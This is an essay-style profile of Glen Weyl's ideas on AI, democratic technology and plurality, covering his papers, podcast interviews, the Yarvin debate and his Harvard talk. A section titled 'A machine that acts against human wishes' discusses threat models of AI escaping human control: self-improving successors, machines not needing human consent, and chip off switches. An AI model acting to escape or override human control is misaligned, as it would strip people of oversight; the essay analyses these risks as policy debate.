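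Weyl also looked for ways to share power inside companies. He had told Wiblin that sending people money would not be enough while a few owners controlled the organisations through which everyone else works together. In 2021 he returned to Russ Roberts's EconTalk for *Glen Weyl on Antitrust, Capitalism, and Radical Reform*, where he argued for reorganising how corporations are governed instead of relying on the usual antitrust remedies.

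### AI as an ideology

In 2020 Weyl and Lanier published an essay in WIRED called "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology". That September Weyl discussed the ideology of AI, central planning, Communist China and technocracy on the podcast Moral Imagination (2020). He was now making the same complaint about AI laboratories that he had made about planners.

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) set out the argument in full. Weyl wrote it with six others, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. They objected to the aim of building machines that surpass people as quickly as possible, which they called "actually existing AI" after the old phrase "actually existing socialism". They did not object to the techniques, many of which they thought useful. They avoided criticizing AGI because they thought it too poorly defined to oppose, and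 feared that opposing it would make it sound like a sensible goal.

Siddarth and colleagues took the aim from the laboratories' own words. OpenAI wanted "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. They found in such statements a commitment to competing with humans and to making machines independent of them, and argued that these lead to centralisation. They reasoned that a laboratory that wants credit for what its machine does alone will put as much money as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible.

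They cited as an extreme case the $1 billion that Microsoft, Weyl's own employer, invested through OpenAI in the language model GPT-3. OpenAI had about 150 staff, so this was nearly $7 million per employee. They said this roughly matched the Soviet Union's investment in 1975 per employee of Gosplan, its planning agency. The comparison is striking but is a poor measure of power, since Gosplan's staff planned a whole economy and OpenAI's were building one product.

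The economic evidence has a different weakness. Siddarth and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that between 1947 and 1987 new technology created work for people about as fast as it took work away. After 1987 it took away more than it created, and labour's share of income fell. But the figures stop in 2017, when DeepMind was seven years old and OpenAI was two, so they show the harm that automation did before either laboratory could have had much effect on the economy.

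They do mark a change in Weyl's position. In 2018 he had called blaming technology "largely an excuse" for failing to reform institutions. The 2021 paper also blames monopoly and weak government, but it reports a growing consensus among economists that the main cause is technology's shift towards replacing workers. Its authors say they disagree on many things, so the emphasis may be Acemoglu's more than Weyl's.

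The paper came out eleven months before ChatGPT. Since then, its claim that the laboratories' approach was unproductive has held up badly, and its warning about centralisation much better. Its deeper claim, that intelligence is social and the laboratories are wrong to think of it as autonomous, conflates where a model's abilities come from with whether it can do a job without help. Those abilities may all come from millions of people, and the model may still work alone, just as a doctor trained by others can. The source of its abilities matters for who should share the income, but it doesn't determine whether the model can replace the doctor.

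### Many truths, and a second look at blockchain

In the Santa Fe Institute's *Glen Weyl & Cris Moore on Plurality, Governance, and Decentralized Society*, recorded on 8 November 2022, Weyl said more than he had before about what AI could be good for. He spoke with Cristopher Moore, a physicist who had served two terms on Santa Fe's city council and studied the algorithms that courts use to decide whom to jail before trial. Moore said even the defendants who look most dangerous have only about a 7% chance of committing a serious crime if released. He thought it pointless to ask whether computers or judges decide better, and wanted both to be open to inspection.

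Weyl thought that asking only how accurate a system is hides whose outlook it represents. People now take standard courses and fill in standard forms so that strangers can make sense of them. He suggested that powerful statistical tools could do this interpreting instead, like the universal translator in *Star Trek*, and leave people free to live more varied lives. He preferred this to using the tools to carry out an existing procedure "7% more accurately". An early example was Polis, a system used in Taiwan that groups people by their opinions and looks for statements on which different groups agree.

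He took the same view of knowledge in general. He pictured science as trees growing outwards from the surface of a sphere, with more room to branch the further they go, whereas some people, he said, imagine it as digging down to a core of truth. Evolution works like his trees, because each new species changes the problem that the others have to solve. He also borrowed an example from Vitalik Buterin, that there is no right way to play chess. This example works against him because chess is finite, which means a best way to play exists in principle, even though nobody has been able to calculate it.

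Weyl concluded that we should give less weight to people who agree because they are alike. If 100 people vote yes or no independently and at random, most of their votes cancel out and the typical margin is about ten, the square root of 100. A bloc of 100 who always vote together has a margin of 100. Counting the bloc as ten votes would give it about the same influence as the independent voters. Weyl now saw quadratic voting as one case of this wider rule. Moore applied the point to information, saying that ten similar people who tell you the same thing have told you less than ten different people would.

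Someone applying the rule has to judge which people are alike, and why. Ten epidemiologists may agree about a virus because they trained together, or because they have seen the same good evidence. A formula that discounts their agreement because of their shared background would also discount that evidence.

Weyl told the podcast that he had been a "total basher" of web3, the movement to rebuild the internet on blockchains, and was now leading what might be the world's largest research consortium on it, with partners including Microsoft, MIT and Harvard. His opinion of the technology had changed less than his role. In 2019 he had told Wiblin that blockchain makes people anonymous and everything they do public, whereas a reputation should be known to some communities and not to others. But he already valued the people around it for their willingness to rethink how society is organised, and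 he was working on alternatives.

"Decentralized Society", the 2022 paper he wrote with Buterin and Puja Ohlhaver, proposed a design to address his old complaint. Web3 dealt in assets that anyone could buy, but a landlord lets a flat to a particular person, whom she trusts because of what others know about him. The paper proposed "soulbound tokens", records of a person's ties and achievements that nobody can sell. Putting such records on a shared ledger could expose information that Weyl had wanted to keep within communities, so the paper also proposed rules for who may see, change or profit from each piece of it.

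## Interviews from 2024 to 2026: Plurality, superintelligence and the AGI race

Weyl and Audrey Tang promoted the book *Plurality* together. In *Plurality* (2024), an episode of the Australian podcast Tech Mirror dated 10 September 2024, they talked for almost an hour and a half about open-source AI, how people could steer and understand AI systems, and technology as public infrastructure. They also gave a long interview to another Australian podcast, Burning Platforms.

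They object to AGI mainly because of who stays in control. Tang explained this in January 2026 on Doom Debates, a podcast whose host, Liron Shapira, thinks AI may soon wipe out humanity. Engineers often promise to keep a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the machine. Tang compared that person to a hamster on a wheel, which may enjoy the exercise but has no say in where the wheel goes. She and Weyl want AI in the loop of humanity instead, helping groups that disagree to work together. Tang also shared Weyl's old objection to Facebook, that maximising one number harms whatever the number leaves out.

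Their usual example of the alternative is Polis, which Taiwan uses to find statements that opposing groups both support. People write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's. Suppose their votes divide them into a group of 600 and a group of 400. One statement is divisive, and 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller support it. Another bridges the groups, with support from 60% and 55%. Both have 580 supporters, so an ordinary poll would rank them equally. Polis can rank them by multiplying the shares of each group in support, which gives 0.09 for the divisive statement and 0.33 for the bridging one.

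Tang had used a related method as digital minister in 2024, when fake videos of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, were advertising investment scams. Polls showed that Taiwanese people disliked censorship. Her ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people, and thousands volunteered to discuss the problem online. They met in 45 rooms of ten, where a participant's idea advanced only if the other nine were convinced. Language models then combined the best ideas. One idea was to label every advert a probable scam unless somebody had signed for it. Tang said that at least 85% of participants supported the package, that the laws had passed by July, and that the fake adverts were gone in 2025.

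Shapira wondered whether the ideas were obvious anyway. Tang replied that the aim was to find ideas that sound obvious once you hear them. That is a good answer, but fraud was an easy case because hardly anyone is in favour of it. There is less common ground to find when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in a dispute over who should pay a tax.

In Foresight Institute's *Can we use AI to build a fairer society?*, Weyl argued that AI could make government more participatory and less centralised if people designed it for that purpose. In AI and Faith's *AI and Plurality*, he argued for involving religious communities in AI's development.

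### The debate with Curtis Yarvin

On 4 September 2025 Weyl debated Curtis Yarvin before an audience at a New York music venue, for Open to Debate's *Should the U.S. Be Ruled by a CEO Dictator?* (2025). Yarvin, a programmer, founded neoreaction, the movement Weyl had warned about in 2019. According to RadicalxChange's *Glen Weyl Debates Curtis Yarvin* (2025), the movement had since interested powerful people, including Elon Musk and JD Vance.

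Yarvin began with companies, arguing that any organisation trying to achieve something works best under one leader, according to *USA*, an unsigned summary on the forum Scanalyst. He said the iPhone comes from Apple and China, which he regards as a small monarchy and a large one, and that the government of California could never have made it. He also said that his system would take little from voters because they already have little influence, since immigration policy ignores what they want. *So, America wants a dictator*, an attendee's account in The Elysian, gives Singapore, Dubai, Hong Kong, and China under Deng Xiaoping as his examples of success.

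These successes are real, and Weyl could hardly defend American democracy as it stands, because he has spent his career arguing that it counts votes badly. He replied that countries that become democratic see their incomes rise by about 20% in the long run, and that about three quarters of Roman emperors died violently. Someone who chooses a dictatorship can't be sure of getting one like Singapore's, and The Elysian makes this statistical point more directly by comparing Yarvin's four examples with the 91 autocracies in the world today.

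Weyl said that his own employer, Microsoft, had flourished because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spread power around. Nadella is still the boss, as Yarvin could answer, but his board can dismiss him, customers can leave and courts can overrule him. Yarvin wanted a ruler above the judges, with control of all law enforcement within a week of taking office. Yarvin's best historical example, Pompey, also had limits on his power. Pompey cleared the Mediterranean of pirates in three months once he had full authority, but a Roman assembly had granted him that authority by law, for a term of three years.

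Weyl's model of an efficient democracy was Taiwan, with its online consultations and its dominance in computer chips. Taiwan is democratic and rich, but it was under martial law until 1987, the year its leading chip maker, TSMC, started with government money. So the chip industry began under the kind of government Yarvin admires, though it has grown enormously under democracy. Weyl discussed the debate again in The Elysian's *Democracy could be incredibly efficient*, which also covered Haier, a Chinese appliance maker that divided 80,000 staff into 2,000 teams that each elect a leader. Haier is better evidence than Nadella that large companies can gain from democracy.

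### The Harvard talk

On 19 November 2025, Weyl gave the Berkman Klein Center talk *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* at Harvard. He argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, religions and democracies can do things no individual can. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he compared this to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which treats all living things and their environment as one system that regulates itself. On this view, AI is another way of extending the relationships between people.

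Weyl then argued that engineers do harm when they build AI as something separate from people. He said digital systems cut off from people are dangerous because they "don't have the feedback to maintain homeostasis", the biological term for keeping a steady balance, as a body does with its temperature by sensing when it is too hot or too cold. He added that they are "not useful" because they play no part in how people produce things.

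His example of a system with good feedback was Kaizen, the continuous improvement method that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. A worker who knows only her own task can't tell whether a change will cause trouble later on the production line. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers have to "take a bet" on what each most needs to know. Workers who got the right information could improve their own step. AI might plausibly help managers make that bet. The example shows that involving people can improve production, but it doesn't show that production without them is useless.

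Weyl's next idea was common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", every courtier can see that the emperor is naked, but each thinks the others may not. When a child laughs, the courtiers learn that everyone else has seen it too, and only then can they act together.

He gave the talk again on 1 December. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and Its Social* reports that he thought China's "50 Cent Army" of online commenters was destroying common knowledge by flooding discussions with distraction, so that people can't tell what others think. He saw the same problem in the West, where social media users badly misjudge how far their political opponents tolerate violence. Weyl wanted every post to carry a label showing which communities endorse it and which reject it.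 The labels could correct such mistakes, but they could also make people follow their side more closely, because they would see its verdict before forming their own. Weyl told the Columbia researchers that they could help by testing such designs in different political settings.

Someone at Harvard asked whether the East or the West would win the AI race. Weyl said that if you are racing towards a wall, "the person who wins is the person who swerves at the end". This is right if a country that rushed out unreliable AI would mostly hurt itself, since its rival would then do well to hold back. But many people who fear AGI think that one reckless developer could harm everyone, in which case holding back alone wouldn't protect a country. And anyone who doubts that there is a danger will keep racing. To persuade either group, Weyl would need to say what the danger is and whom it would harm.

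### Cybernetics, Venice and Jaron Lanier

Weyl and Jaron Lanier, who had called AI an ideology in 2020, discussed the history of that ideology in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a two-part conversation on the podcast Beauty at Work. Lanier told most of it. In the early 1950s the leading thinker about computers was Norbert Wiener, who called his field cybernetics, from the Greek for steering. Wiener pictured computers as a tangle of small devices measuring the world and each other, with people among the connections. A rival group that included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky preferred to think of the computer as a thing in its own right, so they needed another name and chose "artificial intelligence".

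Minsky and Seymour Papert later wrote *Perceptrons*, which proved that the simplest neural networks, those with a single layer, can't learn a rule as basic as "exactly one of these two switches is on". Networks with more layers can, but Lanier said the book left neural network researchers without funding for decades. When computers became powerful enough, neural networks took over the field, and people called them AI. Weyl thought the name "AI" had won because it suited a culture used to economists' talk of agents and utility. Cybernetics sounded like "mumbo jumbo" to anyone who heard a quick explanation.

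Weyl dated the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field to 1954, but it took place in 1956. McCarthy later confirmed part of the story, writing that he had wanted a name that would distance the work from cybernetics. The two camps were less separate than Lanier suggested. The workshop proposal listed neural networks among its topics, and Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on them. The success of neural networks also doesn't prove Wiener right about people. Engineers now use Wiener's kind of machine to pursue Minsky's goal of a machine that can work alone.

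Weyl traced neural networks back to an older precursor, the election of the Doge, the ruler of Venice. On Beauty at Work, he described about a hundred councils in the thirteenth century, each helping to elect the next set, and said a diagram of them looked almost exactly like a neural network. The actual procedure, adopted in 1268, was a single chain that alternated lotteries with elections. The Great Council drew 30 members by lot, and another draw cut them to 9. The 9 elected 40, a draw cut those to 12, and the 12 elected 25. A draw cut the 25 to 9, who elected 45, and a last draw left 11, who elected the 41 men who chose the Doge.

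The lotteries made it hard for any family to know whom to bribe. They also weaken the comparison, because a neural network learns by strengthening and weakening its connections after each mistake, while the Venetians kept none of theirs from one election to the next. Weyl had a stronger case when he said that people had sophisticated ways of combining judgments long before anyone thought about AI.

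When the host asked what he and Lanier disagreed about, Weyl said that Lanier puts more weight on the uniqueness of humans. Weyl cares more about diversity, and sees value in nature and potentially in machines. He dislikes AI's "totalizing narrow singularity", the attitude that one thing will replace everything else. Lanier replied that technology makes no sense without someone who benefits from it, and that if the beneficiary isn't people in general, it ends up being whoever owns the biggest computer.

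Weyl thought his difference with Lanier rarely mattered in practice. But it would matter a great deal if thousands of very different AI systems came to run the economy without people. Lanier would have a clear reason to object, while Weyl would need a reason other than lack of diversity, since the systems would be diverse.

### A machine that acts against human wishes

Weyl told Beauty at Work that corporations, religions and democracies are superintelligences by every definition anyone has given. But no existing corporation can meet the definition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word popular. He allowed that a group could be a superintelligence, but only if it vastly outperformed every thinking system that exists today.

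A corporation also depends on people to carry out its orders, and they can refuse, strike or tell a newspaper. A machine that could run its own computers and factories would not need their consent. Weyl accepted that corporations and religions had done "all kinds of problematic things", even with people inside them at every step. If AI is like a very powerful corporation, the resemblance is a reason to worry about it. The comparison is still a useful reminder that people have learned to use courts, elections and competition to restrain organisations too complicated for anyone to understand, though learning this took centuries of trial and error.

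Shapira pressed Tang on this point in their January 2026 debate. Weyl wasn't there, and Tang's answers aren't necessarily his. Shapira asked whether a city block full of computers would one day be more capable than everyone now alive combined. Tang agreed that it would, but thought communities using AI would become wise enough to keep up. She cited the historian Yuval Harari's argument that slow-growing crops had domesticated the much faster farmers. Shapira answered that farmers had changed the apple almost beyond recognition, and might eventually print apples without the tree.

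He then asked about the speed of AI progress. If an AI system could write its own successor, and that one the next, AI might go from its first generation to its ninetieth in a week. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in about 2032, he said, which left seven years to reform society. Tang answered that Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS, prepared at once for the next epidemic, and reported only seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. She expected people to learn from small AI disasters in the same way. This works only if the small disasters come first and leave enough time to learn from them, which Shapira doubted.

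Tang would not estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and called it "Not a Number", saying that nobody can see inside today's models well enough to judge. Shapira found this odd, since she put the chance of a nuclear war that halves the world's population by 2100 at roughly 50%. He also asked whether governments should build an off switch into AI chips. Tang thought this defensible but unlikely. She compared it to asking people to give up refrigerators before anyone had replaced the gas that was destroying the ozone layer, and wanted to first develop AI that people can inspect. She said "we're certainly doomed" if humanity fails to switch to such designs and gets stuck.

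Tang had also written that "we, the people" are already the superintelligence, much as Weyl says. But using the same word for people and machines doesn't make a superintelligent machine any easier to control, and Tang accepted that such a machine could far surpass today's institutions, with possibly fatal results.

### Useful without people?

A mathematical result published a year after the Harvard talk was a hard case for the claim that AI cut off from people is "not useful". On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two of them grows with their size. With the method taught in school, doubling the width of very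 large grids multiplies the work by eight. Decades of human research had cut that to about 5.2. A faster method, which OpenAI published in October and outside researchers have since re-proved, cuts it to about 4.8. The November paper adds a proof that no method can do better, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Many experts had expected an exponent of 2, so the system was not just repeating what they believed.

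We can only infer what Weyl could fairly reply. He could point out that the system learned from human mathematics, but so does every human mathematician. He could also say that the exponent describes enormous grids, and that a method with a better exponent may still be slower at the sizes people use. This second reply would save his claim only if "useful" meant "already in use". Examples from production don't always support him either, since The Elysian describes Chinese "dark factories" that need no lights because nobody works in them.

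Weyl's best reply would be that AI always needs some source of correction, and that people are the only good source for much of what matters. A computer program can check every step of a proof, so a mathematical AI's errors can be caught without human feedback. But no program can detect that a hospital or a school is treating people badly, so the people affected have to say so. This position is sensible, but it is narrower than what Weyl said at Harvard, and it applies to fewer cases whenever someone invents another automatic check.

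Weyl's work in 2026 starts from a different problem than the Harvard talk, whose abstract had mentioned AI's "disappointing real-world performance". With James Evans and Chris White, he wrote *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) for Noema, supported by a coalition of 23 people. The essay argues that AI's raw capability is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it. It opens with the US government ordering Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable models. Within hours, the company disabled them for every customer.

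The essay calls for "reverse alignment", the redesign of institutions, skills and rules so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. Weyl discussed it with five others on 24 August 2026 at a RadicalxChange salon, *Reverse Alignment* (2026). The organisers complained that making AI follow human values gets billions, while preparing society's institutions for AI gets "almost nothing". *Reverse alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is plausible that well-aligned AI with the wrong institutions would turn out badly. The post's author found some of Weyl's new argument familiar. Weyl had criticised effective altruists in 2019 for reasoning among themselves.
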